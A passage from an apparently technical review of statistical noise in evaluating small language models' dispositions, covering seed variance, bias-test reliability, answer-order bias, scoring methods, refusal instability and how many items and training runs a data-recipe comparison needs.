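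Rounding probably explains why runs with the same seed differ. The chips add long lists of numbers in an order that can vary, and because they round as they go, a different order can change the last digits of the total. In a shorter experiment, the distance between the parameters of runs with the same seed and software was about 0.00025% of the parameters' overall size after one training step and about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of the first full rerun, the distance between its parameters and the original run's was 94% of the distance between runs with different seeds.

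The seed determines both a model's starting parameters and its document order. Two further runs each combined the starting parameters of one released model with the document order of another. The average correlation was 0.822 between models that shared only the starting parameters, 0.822 between models that shared only the order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither.

Giving every recipe the same seed is therefore unlikely to remove much noise, especially because a shared seed can't put different corpora in the same document order. Even the small advantage of sharing a seed disappears on harmless requests, where the average correlation was 0.819 for runs with the same seed and 0.851 for runs with different ones. This evidence is limited because the reruns repeat one model from one recipe, and the correlations measure which prompts the models comply with rather than how often they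 comply.

### Gender bias: real differences or weak tests?

Refusals require post-training, but researchers can measure gender bias in a base model directly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same corpus but different starting parameters and different batches of text. One test, CrowS-Pairs, counts how often a model prefers the more stereotypical of two sentences. Another counts how often it prefers male words to female ones.

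Accuracy on capability tests was generally consistent between runs, but bias scores varied widely. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the models don't differ this much in bias, and that the scores vary because the bias tests have too few items or badly written ones. The spread of scores can't confirm this hypothesis, because real differences between the models would produce the same spread.

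Such a test can be unreliable even when a model's probabilities for the same sentences hardly change from one measurement to the next, because the sentences are only a sample. A run might give a higher probability to the stereotypical version of a particular sentence because of some accident in how it learned those words, without being more biased in general. If ten equally biased runs each had an independent 50% chance of favoring the stereotype on each of 100 pairs, the highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 15 points.

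As with refusals, runs with similar total scores gave different answers to individual items. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often runs chose the same answers on two science tests, using a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the end of training, agreement was about 0.5, even though the runs had similar accuracy.

Testers can separate the two explanations by measuring each run more than once, changing something that shouldn't matter each time. The spread of these repeated measurements predicts how much the runs' average scores would vary if the runs didn't differ, as with the recipe means in $Q$. Any variation beyond that reflects real differences between the runs.

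Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) showed in *The MultiBERTs* that some differences between runs are real. They trained 25 copies of BERT, a language model of about 110 million parameters that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. To measure bias, they trained a small classifier on top of each copy to decide whom a pronoun refers to, then tested it on Winogender, a set of sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between the classifier's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and that occupation's actual gender balance in the United States. A score of 0 means that the classifier's choices don't follow the real imbalance.

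The scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining run, while accuracy stayed close to 62.6%. Some of this variation could have come from the small classifiers, so Sellam and colleagues trained five for each copy of BERT and averaged their scores. Across the 25 copies, the averages had a mean of 0.45 and a spread of 0.11. When they instead averaged random groups of five scores, ignoring which copy each came from, the spread fell to 0.05. It would have stayed about the same if the pretraining run had made no difference.

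Squaring these figures gives 0.0121 for the variance between runs and at most 0.0025 for the part that chance in the small classifiers could explain. At least 79% of the variance therefore comes from pretraining, which is strong evidence that the runs differ on these sentences. Retraining the classifier doesn't change the 60 occupations, though, so it only partly addresses the objection that the sample of items is small.

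They used a method that resamples both the test items and the training runs. They trained 25 more classifiers for each of several copies. The average score was 0.368 for one copy and 0.571 for another (p = 0.009). They chose to test this pair after noticing that the second copy stood out, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Still, unreliable test items alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

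The two studies don't contradict each other, because they use different tests and different kinds of model. *PolyPythias* could be right about CrowS-Pairs even though the Winogender differences are real. To check whether each test can distinguish between runs, researchers could divide its items into random halves and score every run on both halves. If runs that score high on one half also score high on the other, they really differ in whatever the test measures. If the scores are unrelated, the test is too weak to compare runs. The *PolyPythias* models are public, so this would require no new training.

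Sellam and colleagues also continued pretraining each of the 25 copies on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns, which allows a comparison between signal and noise. The average bias score fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). They compared each copy with itself before the change, so differences between the original runs largely cancelled out. This design is much more sensitive than comparing separate runs, but it works only when a team can apply the data change to an existing model.

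They then trained 25 new copies from scratch on the altered text. The average score was 0.192, which is 0.23 below the original models' average and about twice the spread between original runs. That is a large difference for a change in data, but the comparison doesn't isolate the data, because the new copies also trained with 20 hidden words per passage, while the originals had up to 80.

These new copies were harder to compare with the ones that had only continued training on altered text. Their bias differed by 0.064. When Sellam and colleagues allowed only for variation between runs, the p-value was 0.005. When they allowed only for variation between the 60 occupations, it was 0.053. Allowing for both raised it to 0.132, so chance could easily explain a difference that had looked convincing. Anyone who tests data recipes on a small set of disposition items could also mistake chance for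 a real difference.

Bias towards individual occupations is even less stable. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, tested five of the BERT runs on sentences such as "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions. For each profession, they divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". These ratios had a correlation of about 0.60 between runs. If all the runs vary to a similar degree, about 60% of the variation between professions is common to them, and the rest is specific to each run.

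That is lower than the 0.811 for refusals, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ and only the refusal figure is corrected for measurement noise. Tang and Jiang used one sentence pattern at a time, so the ratios may reflect how a model handles that pattern as much as what it associates with the profession. They also acknowledge that scores from such patterns don't directly predict how biased a model will be in use. Still, the result shows that a claim like "this corpus makes models associate nurses with women" needs evidence from more than one pretraining run.

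### Cognitive biases and alignment scenarios

Researchers who repeat only the post-training can mistake the effect of a pretraining run for the effect of pretraining data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested models for 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They post-trained two base models, of 7 and 11 billion parameters, on each of two sets of instructions with three seeds. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on exam questions did. They concluded that biases come mainly from pretraining, because models with the same base model had more similar biases than models trained on the same instructions.

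That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that the pretraining data is responsible. The two base models differ in data, architecture and pretraining run, and Itzhak and colleagues had only one run of each. Even when two base models have the same data and architecture, models built on the same base agree far more about which prompts to refuse than models built on different bases. So some grouping by base model would be likely whatever the pretraining data.

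The estimates for refusals come from a single family of models, all post-trained the same way except for the change in safety examples. Another family could have more or less run-to-run noise. Post-training may also hide or exaggerate differences between base models, so a $Q$ near 1 for refusals isn't a reliable guide to what testers would find before post-training.

This is a particular problem for alignment scenarios, in which testers compare the probabilities a model gives to an honest and a deceptive action. None of these five studies uses such scenarios on small base models. Comparing probabilities should help because it would avoid post-training noise and refusal-classifier errors, but a model that barely understands the scenarios might give answers that vary from run to run as much as individual refusals do. Testers could check this on DataDecide's existing 1B models without further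 training.

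## How much does the score change when only the prompt changes?

Rewording the instructions or swapping the answers can change a model's disposition score. Part of the change is scatter with no identifiable cause. For example, a score might be 41% in one prompt format and 47% in another. Averaging over formats brings the result closer to a stable value. If scores vary between formats with a standard deviation of 6 points, the average over eight formats has a standard error of about 2 points ($6/\sqrt{8}$).

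Averaging over more formats makes the score more precise but doesn't remove a systematic bias, which pushes the score in the same direction in every format. If a model tends to choose the option labeled "A", and the honest action is always "A", the model will look honest however the testers word the rest of the prompt.

Bias does less harm in a comparison between data recipes if it affects all the models equally. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, show why, using a comparison between small models and compressed copies of them. Suppose a classifier recognises a share $s$ of real refusals and correctly passes over a share $c$ of other answers. If a model's true refusal rate is $\pi$, the measured rate is

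$$m = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi).$$

When $s$ and $c$ are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by $s + c - 1$. With $s = 0.8$ and $c = 0.9$, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. The models stay in the same order as long as the classifier is better than chance. But if $s$ or $c$ differs between the models, the classifier can produce a measured gap when the true gap is zero. A prompt format can do the same if it affects some models more than others.

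### Opinions that came from the answer order

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) is an early account of the problem for questions with no right answer. Researchers had been giving opinion surveys to language models and comparing the answers with those of human groups to find out whose views the models represent. To test this method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models, with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a demographic survey by the US Census Bureau. Each prompt listed the answers beside letters and ended with "Answer:", and they recorded the probability the model gave each letter.

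Normalised entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability across the answers to a question. It is 0 if one answer gets all the probability and 1 if every answer gets an equal share. The entropy of people's answers varies greatly between questions. The population splits almost evenly on sex, but most people say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. A given base model's entropy was similar for both questions and depended much more on the model's size than on the question.

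They suspected that the models were responding to the letters. To check, they put the answers in every possible order (up to 5,000 orders for the longest questions) and calculated

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{"A"}) - \frac{1}{k},$$

where $P(\text{"A"})$ is the average probability of the letter "A" over all orders and $k$ is the number of options. A model that ignores the letters has an A-bias of 0, and one that always picks "A" on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.5. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was particularly strong in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Simply reversing "male" and "female" could make GPT-2, one of the smallest models, seem to represent a population with far too many women instead of far too many men.

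Averaging each model's answers over all the orders removed the base models' apparent opinions. The normalised entropy of their answers was close to 1 on every question, regardless of model size. Post-trained models varied more between questions but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but it was nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

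The differences between models seen with the standard order also disappeared, so anyone comparing data recipes could mistake an effect of answer order for an effect of the data. An earlier study had found that base models were most aligned with groups such as political moderates and people with lower incomes. On the surveys it used, those groups' answers were the closest to an even split. A model that gives every answer the same average probability will resemble them most, whatever text it was trained on.

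Researchers disagree about whether models respond to the letter or to its position. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a substantial bias toward "A" even when it wasn't the first option. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) also reports a preference for "A" regardless of position. In its tests, GPT-2 was almost always right when the answer was "A" and almost always wrong otherwise. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a test of cultural values, reviews evidence on both sides, including studies that found a preference for later options. It also says the preference varies between models, even within a family. A fixed answer order therefore shifts each model's score by a different amount, and comparing models won't cancel the bias.

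Larger models usually have weaker preferences for particular answers. *RBCorr* (2026) reports that larger and post-trained versions of a model generally spread their answers more evenly over the options than smaller and base versions do. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that using one fixed order changed the overall rate of abstaining by only 0.21 points, although 7.8% of items switched between abstaining and answering. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models, including reasoning models, still have an extreme preference for "yes" or "no".

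### A model that always likes "A"

Suppose a small model picks "A" 90% of the time, whichever action is labeled "A". A tester gives it 1,000 scenarios in which "A" is an honest action and "B" is a deceptive one, and the model scores 90% for honesty. When the tester swaps the actions, the model scores 10%. The average over both orders is 50%. The content of the actions has no effect on what the model picks, so it would be a mistake to call it honest, deceptive or evenly balanced based on any of these scores.

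Now suppose a sibling trained on another data recipe picks "A" 70% of the time. If the honest action is always option "A", the recipes appear to differ by 20 points in honesty. More pretraining runs wouldn't necessarily expose the mistake, because if the data reliably changes the models' preference for "A", the gap will appear in every run and $Q$ will be high.

Using both orders removes this false difference, but a model can still score 50% without responding to the content of the actions. The tester can check for this by counting how often the model picks the same action in both orders. A model that picks "A" 90% of the time regardless of content will pick the same action in only 18% of scenarios ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$), and a model that guesses at random will do so in 50%. A model that decides entirely by content will pick the same action in every scenario, even if it is honest in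 exactly half of them.

Real models can be this extreme. Abbas and colleagues tested eight post-trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on HaluEval, where the model chooses between a correct answer and a made-up one. The table gives two models' accuracy with lettered options.

| Model | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 97.5% | 0.5% | 49.0% |
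| TinyLlama-1.1B | 18.8% | 80.2% | 49.5% |

The smaller model nearly always picks the first option, while TinyLlama usually picks the second. On average across the eight models and the tests they took, the models kept the same answer in only 45% of cases when the options were reversed.

Balancing the order can also hide a weak tendency. Suppose a model with no letter preference would choose the honest action 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Now suppose it also has a preference for "A" that multiplies the odds of that option by 9. With the honest action first, the odds become 13.5 to 1, and the model chooses it 93.1% of the time. With the honest action second, the odds are 1 to 6, and it chooses it 14.3% of the time. The average is 53.7%, so the letter preference reduces a 10-point lean to less than 4 points.

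A sibling with the same tendency but no letter preference would score 60%, and a tester could mistake the difference for an effect on honesty. Averaging the log-odds would recover the 60%, but only if the two influences multiply the odds.

Siblings quite likely differ in their letter preferences, because changes much smaller than a new data recipe can alter them. When Abbas and colleagues compressed eight models by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, the rate of choosing the first option changed significantly in all of them. It rose in five and fell in three, by up to 11 points.

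### Scoring the full answer

To answer a lettered multiple-choice question, a model has to compare the options, keep track of which letter goes with its choice, and produce that letter rather than the answer itself. *OLMES*, a standard for testing language models (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), points out that this format is unnatural for a model that has only learned to continue text.

The usual remedy is cloze scoring, the comparison of whole endings described earlier. The prompt contains no list of answers, so neither letters nor order can affect the score.

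But the tester has to decide how to allow for length and for how common each phrase is. Gu and colleagues compare four scores for an answer $a$ to a question $q$. They are the raw log-probability $\ln P(a \mid q)$, the same figure divided by the number of tokens or by the number of characters, and

$$\ln \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid u)},$$

where $u$ is just the word "Answer:". This last score measures how much the question raises the answer's probability.

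The choice of scoring method can reverse the result. In the earlier example, the model gave "tell the client" a probability of 0.03 and "say nothing" 0.02. "Tell the client" scores higher on raw probability and also after dividing by the number of characters. But suppose the two endings have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.002 after "Answer:" alone. The scenario then makes "tell the client" 3 times as likely and "say nothing" 10 times as likely, so "say nothing" scores higher if we measure how much the scenario raises each probability.

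On a capability test, researchers can choose the score that gives the highest accuracy. Gu and colleagues did this with 15 base models and found that the best choice depended on the test. Dividing by the number of characters was best for every model on HellaSwag, while the comparison with "Answer:" was best for every model on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. A disposition test has no accuracy to guide the choice, so testers should choose a score before seeing the results. It would also be sensible to check whether the other scores rank the recipes in the same order.

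Abbas and colleagues show how much the measured difference between two nearly identical models can depend on the scoring method. They compared SmolLM2-1.7B with its 4-bit copy on the same 2,000 HaluEval questions. Compression appeared to raise accuracy by 9.8 points when they scored answers by average log-probability per token, but by only 0.8 points when they used total log-probability. With lettered options, compression appeared to lower accuracy by 13.6 points when the options were in their original order and by 7.3 points when the results were averaged over both orders.

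Across 64 such comparisons, covering different models, levels of compression and sets of questions, the changes measured with cloze scoring had a correlation of only 0.10 with those measured with lettered scoring. Noise alone would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.77. Rotating the options so that each one appeared in every position raised it only to 0.13, so balancing the order doesn't make lettered scoring equivalent to cloze scoring. The two methods seem to measure partly different things, and it is hard to tell which is better when the test has no right answers.

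Cloze scoring can't handle an option such as "none of the above", and it works badly when a question depends on seeing the alternatives. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared cloze and lettered scoring on 22 models without giving them worked examples. Lettered scoring did much better on ARC Easy (89.1% against 62.6%) and MMLU (63.6% against 40.1%). Cloze scoring did better on HellaSwag (70.8% against 34.4%) and PIQA (78.0% against 60.3%), where the answers continue a passage or complete a task.

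This suggests writing disposition items for small models as stories that either action could naturally continue. An item that asks which of two plans the assistant would prefer is harder to convert to this format, because with cloze scoring the model is scored on each plan without the other in the prompt.

### When lettered choices start to work

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models have a strong A-bias because the ability to answer lettered questions appears only at sufficient scale. The amount and kind of training also matter. *OLMoE* (2024) describes a model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Its score on lettered MMLU questions began to rise only after about a trillion training tokens.

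*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that a 1B base model trained on 4 trillion tokens struggled to beat guessing on lettered tests. *OPEN-1B* (2026) repeated the MMLU test on that model and got the same score of 26.9%, where guessing gives 25%. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* suggests that models below a certain size may need training data that resembles the test. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) tested a 1.6B model throughout training with both lettered and cloze scoring, and concluded that cloze scoring measured its progress more reliably.

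Some smaller models learn to answer with letters. On ARC Easy, Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B scored higher with letters than with cloze scoring, as did three larger models. SmolLM2-135M, SmolLM2-360M and TinyLlama-1.1B fell to chance with letters. TinyLlama has more than twice as many parameters as the Qwen model, so size can't be the only explanation. All of these models have had post-training, which ablation models usually lack.

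DataDecide's 1B models trained on about 100 billion tokens and its 150M models on about 15 billion, far fewer than the trillion that OLMoE needed. A lettered disposition test would probably measure these models' letter preferences more than their dispositions. Cloze scoring is safer, but it can't make a model understand a scenario. With cloze scoring, SmolLM2-135M scored 47.6% on HaluEval and TinyLlama scored 54.5%, so removing the letters didn't reveal much ability.

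### What the error bars of *Alignment Pretraining* contain

Tice and colleagues taught their 6.9B models the format instead. Multiple-choice questions made up one billion of the 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a final stage that used mostly higher-quality text. A billion tokens would be nearly 7% of all the training data for one of DataDecide's 150M models. That would be a substantial addition to every recipe being compared, and such a small model might still not learn the format.

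Tice and colleagues' eight formats are based on four layouts, which differ in details such as whether the word "Options:" introduces the list and whether the instruction to reply with a letter comes before or after the list. They also measured how much probability each model gave to the first option. With most prompts it was between 40% and 60%, so balancing the order should work well. If a model had a 60% preference for "A" and a 60% lean towards honesty, the average over both orders would be 59.6%, almost the same as the true lean. But all eight formats ask for a letter, so the average would still include any bias from lettered questions in general.

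The error bars on their misalignment rates are the standard error of the mean across the eight formats. For the model trained on unfiltered text, this is about 2 points, so its scores in individual formats had a standard deviation of roughly 6 points. The error bars show how much the average might change with other similar prompts.

The error bars don't show how much the misalignment rate would change with another training run. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, using about 20,000 H100 hours. If a different seed raised the rate by 5 points in every prompt format, the error bars would stay the same size. The seed noise at this scale is unknown, so we can't tell from the error bars whether a gap of a few points between two of their models comes from the data.

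Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford to repeat the runs. They cite evidence, including *PolyPythias*, that training is surprisingly stable across seeds. *PolyPythias* found stable capability scores, but its bias scores varied widely between runs, so it is weak evidence that dispositions are stable. Tice and colleagues also tested checkpoints throughout midtraining, which shows how a score develops within a run but not where another run would end up.

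These error bars may be too wide for comparing two existing models, however. Both models answer in the same eight formats, so a format that raises both scores by 5 points widens both error bars without changing the difference between them. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the difference in scores for each format and then the standard error of the eight differences.

### Personality tests

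Personality questionnaires are especially sensitive to wording. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) collected more than 2 million responses from 25 open models of 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. Reordering the questions alone could shift the scores considerably. Larger models were only slightly more stable, and even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 on five-point scales. If two models averaged 3.6 and 3.9 for agreeableness, a single version of the questionnaire could easily rank them in the wrong order.

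Other evidence is more favourable to large models. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests for language models, reports that Flan-PaLM, which ranges from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, is more reliable in its larger versions. This is compatible with the less favourable evidence if larger models are more consistent but still not consistent enough for fine comparisons.

Prompt changes that would seem trivial to a person can reverse a result. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes an experiment in which replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's moral preferences. In another experiment, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. If a scale has equal numbers of opposite statements, a model that agrees with all of them would score in the middle, just as a model that always picks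 "A" scores 50% when testers balance the order of the options.

Reversing the direction of a rating scale can also change the score. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that doing so moved a 3.5-billion-parameter model's average survey answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper suggests that the model's small size may be one reason, though it is several times larger than a typical ablation model.

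Repeating the same questionnaire doesn't reveal these problems. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine large commercial models, five times each in Chinese and in English. The answers were repeatable enough to identify which model gave them, but the profiles depended on the language and the prompt. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found more variation even in repeated tests. Models' scores changed more than people's, both on retesting and after rewording.

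None of these studies tested a model with fewer than 1 billion parameters, so we have no direct estimate of how much rewording a questionnaire changes the scores of a 150M or 300M model. There's little reason to expect models that small to be more consistent than larger ones.

### Refusals that change from one answer to the next

When a model writes freely, its answer can change even if the prompt doesn't. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four post-trained models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, all much larger than ablation models. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. Another language model labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model,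 18–28% of requests received more than one label.

Part of this variation comes from changing the temperature and part from the seeds. At temperature 0, 5–12% of requests received different labels across five seeds, and at temperature 1, 13–24% did. Rounding on the chips can change an answer even at temperature 0. The labelling model also adds noise. One model gave identical text all five times for 154 requests, but the labels still differed for nine of them.

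A single answer to a request can therefore be misleading. At temperature 1, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common label from five answers 90.3% of the time, compared with 98.7% at temperature 0. A model's overall refusal rate is much more stable, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel out. Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse or comply with a quarter of the 876 requests, and always treats the rest the same way. With one answer per request, its refusal rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. More answers per request would reduce that further, but wouldn't reduce the noise between training runs.

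Sampling more answers doesn't correct a systematic error in counting refusals, either. Abbas and colleagues first used a common method that searches the start of each answer for phrases such as "I can't". On a sample chosen partly to include known failures, it found only a third of the refusals that human annotators identified. With those known failures excluded, it found 60% of them. One family of models wrote its refusals with curly apostrophes, which the list of phrases didn't include. If models trained on one data recipe used curly apostrophes and models trained on another used straight ones, this method could show a large difference in refusal rates even if the models refused equally often.

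## How many items, prompts and training runs does a comparison need?

When a team compares two data recipes, the training runs, the items and the prompt formats all add noise to the same gap. To combine them, let $y_{krif}$ be the score of run $r$ of recipe $k$ on item $i$ in format $f$, and split it into parts:

$$y_{krif} = \mu + a_k + b_i + c_f + u_{kr} + (ab)_{ki} + (ac)_{kf} + e_{krif}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average and $a_k$ is the effect of recipe $k$, which the team wants to estimate. The terms $b_i$ and $c_f$ are high for items and formats that raise every model's score. The term $u_{kr}$ is the chance deviation of one training run. The term $(ab)_{ki}$ is large if recipe $k$'s models score unusually on item $i$, and $(ac)_{kf}$ is the equivalent for formats. Everything else, including the randomness of sampled answers, goes into $e_{krif}$.

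Now suppose each recipe has $R$ runs, and every model gets the same $n$ items in the same $F$ formats. The team averages each recipe's scores and subtracts one average from the other. Because $\mu$, $b_i$ and $c_f$ are in both averages, they cancel. This leaves the true gap plus noise, with a variance of

$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = \frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{format}}}{F} + \varepsilon$$

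The first term has a 2 because each recipe has its own runs, and their variances add. In the second term, $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ is the variance across items of the gap between the two recipes. It is zero if one recipe's models refuse 10 points more often on every item. If the gap is 40 points on some items and −20 on others, another sample of items could easily give a different average. Similarly, $\sigma^2_{\text{format}}$ is the variance of the gap across formats. The residual $\varepsilon$ comes mostly from individual runs reacting differently to individual items, and it shrinks as either $R$ or $n$ grows. The formula leaves out any bias that shifts the score in the same direction in every format, because averaging can't remove it.

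Chang and colleagues' correlations between models give rough estimates of these terms for refusals. By these estimates, compliance rates vary between jailbreak prompts with a standard deviation of about 36 points, and 78% of this variance is common to all recipes. The table applies these estimates to a comparison of two recipes with one run each and 20 answers per prompt. There is no format term because the test uses one format.

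| Source of noise in the gap | Standard error with 100 prompts | With 3,212 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Runs differ in how often they comply | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Recipes differ in which prompts they comply with | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Runs differ in which prompts they comply with | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Sampled answers | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Extra noise if each recipe got different prompts | 4.5 | 0.8 |

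The last row shows why sharing items helps. With 100 prompts, giving each recipe its own sample would add nearly as much noise as the training runs do. If all the recipes use the same prompts, dropping 97% of the prompts raises total noise only from 4.9 to 5.5 points.

### Items and repeated answers

If a single model gives one answer to each of $n$ unrelated items and its rate is $p$, the standard error from the choice of items is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a rate of 40%, that is 4.9 percentage points with 100 items, 1.5 with 1,000 and 0.8 with 4,000.

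To decide whether that is precise enough, researchers calculate power, the probability that a test detects a true effect. They usually want at least 80%, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020). With the usual 5% limit on false alarms, a gap counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of results to pass that threshold, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above it. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 2.8 standard errors.

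Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, turns this into a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference $\delta$ between two models:

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{\delta}\right)^2\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)$$

The 2.8 (more exactly, 2.802) is the number of standard errors mentioned above. $\omega^2$ is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' expected scores. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's answers to the same item vary, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers each model gives per item.

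In Miller's example, both models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and the answers have no randomness. Miller takes $\omega^2$ to be 1/9 and concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items. Those assumptions give an $\omega^2$ of 1/12, so 727 items would be enough. Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 items is still sensible.

The formula assumes unrelated items, but many tests contain groups of related items. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. Disposition tests often have the same structure. In Chang and colleagues' test, 1,212 of the jailbreak prompts combine 300 harmful requests with 91 templates, so they provide less information than 1,212 unrelated prompts would.

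If a model writes its answers, testers also have to choose between testing more items and collecting more answers per item. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from the choice of items, from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same item differently each time. Their variances add up to the total variance. After comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so averaging repeated answers reduces the total noise a lot.

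If a tester compares only two models' overall scores on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Wang tested only questions with right answers. For refusals, the benefit of sampling several answers per prompt depends on the number of prompts. Chang and colleagues' figures imply that, with 100 prompts, taking one answer per prompt instead of 20 would raise sampling noise from about 1.1 points to 4.9. With all 3,212 prompts, the rise would be only from 0.2 to 0.9, which hardly matters compared with 4.9 points of run-to-run noise. They needed the repeated answers to study individual prompts, but a team measuring only overall rates with that many prompts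 could do without most of them.

Miller's formula and Wang's three types of noise leave out the variation between training runs, so both methods can show that two particular models differ, but not that their data recipes do. Wang points out that the usual calculation from question-level results fails for training seeds. A training seed can shift the answers to many questions together, so its effect may not average out over questions the way independent sampling noise does.

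### The number of training runs

Suppose the team has unlimited items and formats, so that only run-to-run noise is left. In the refusal test, one model's compliance rate estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 points. With one run per recipe, the difference between two recipes then has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 3.44$, or 4.9 points, and the minimum detectable difference is 13.6 points.

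That is large compared with the differences that the team is likely to find. If recipe effects follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 3.5 points found in the refusal test, two random recipes differ by about 4 points on average. To detect a difference $\delta$, the team needs about

$$R = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma_{\text{run}}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs per recipe. This gives 2 runs for a 10-point difference, 8 for 5 points and 12 for 4 points.

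These counts are too low for small experiments because the formula treats the run-to-run noise as known. A team that estimates the noise from a few runs has to allow for error in the estimate, and a $t$-test does this by raising the threshold for significance. With two runs per recipe, the gap has to exceed 4.3 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96, and the power to detect a 10-point difference is 37%. To get above 80%, the team needs four runs per recipe for a 10-point difference and nine for a 5-point difference.

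| Runs per recipe | Minimum detectable difference if the noise is known | If the team estimates it from these runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 points | no estimate possible |
| 2 | 9.6 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Testing many recipes at once helps with this problem. If run-to-run noise is similar across 25 recipes, two runs of each give a good estimate of it, and the power to detect a 10-point difference between a given pair rises from 37% to about 80%. But 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and at the 5% level about 15 pairs would look different even if all the recipes were equivalent. With three runs per recipe, a simple correction for 300 comparisons raises the minimum detectable difference from 7.9 to about 12.9 points.

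Card and colleagues warn that when an experiment has too little power, its significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect and sometimes reverse it. With one run per recipe, a measured gap has to exceed 9.5 points to be significant. If the true difference is 4 points, about 13% of comparisons will produce a significant gap, and that gap will always be more than twice the true size. About 2% of these significant gaps will have the wrong sign.

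### One run gives no estimate of the noise

The calculation for one run per recipe relies on a noise estimate that someone else made by repeating runs. If a team trains two models and finds a gap of 8 points, that gap combines the effect of the data with the chance deviations of both runs, and the data may account for all or none of it. The team can't estimate the run-to-run noise from its own two runs, because the divisor $K(R-1)$ in the formula for $s^2_{\text{run}}$ is zero when $R$ is 1. Error bars from items, formats or checkpoints don't help, because they measure other kinds of variation.

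A team can use fewer training runs by repeating only a baseline recipe and assuming that the others are equally noisy. For a single comparison, this is less efficient. With six runs in total, the smallest detectable difference is 10.6 points with three runs per recipe, but about 14 points with five runs of the baseline and one of the new recipe. Repeating only the baseline makes more sense when a team wants to screen many new recipes against it.

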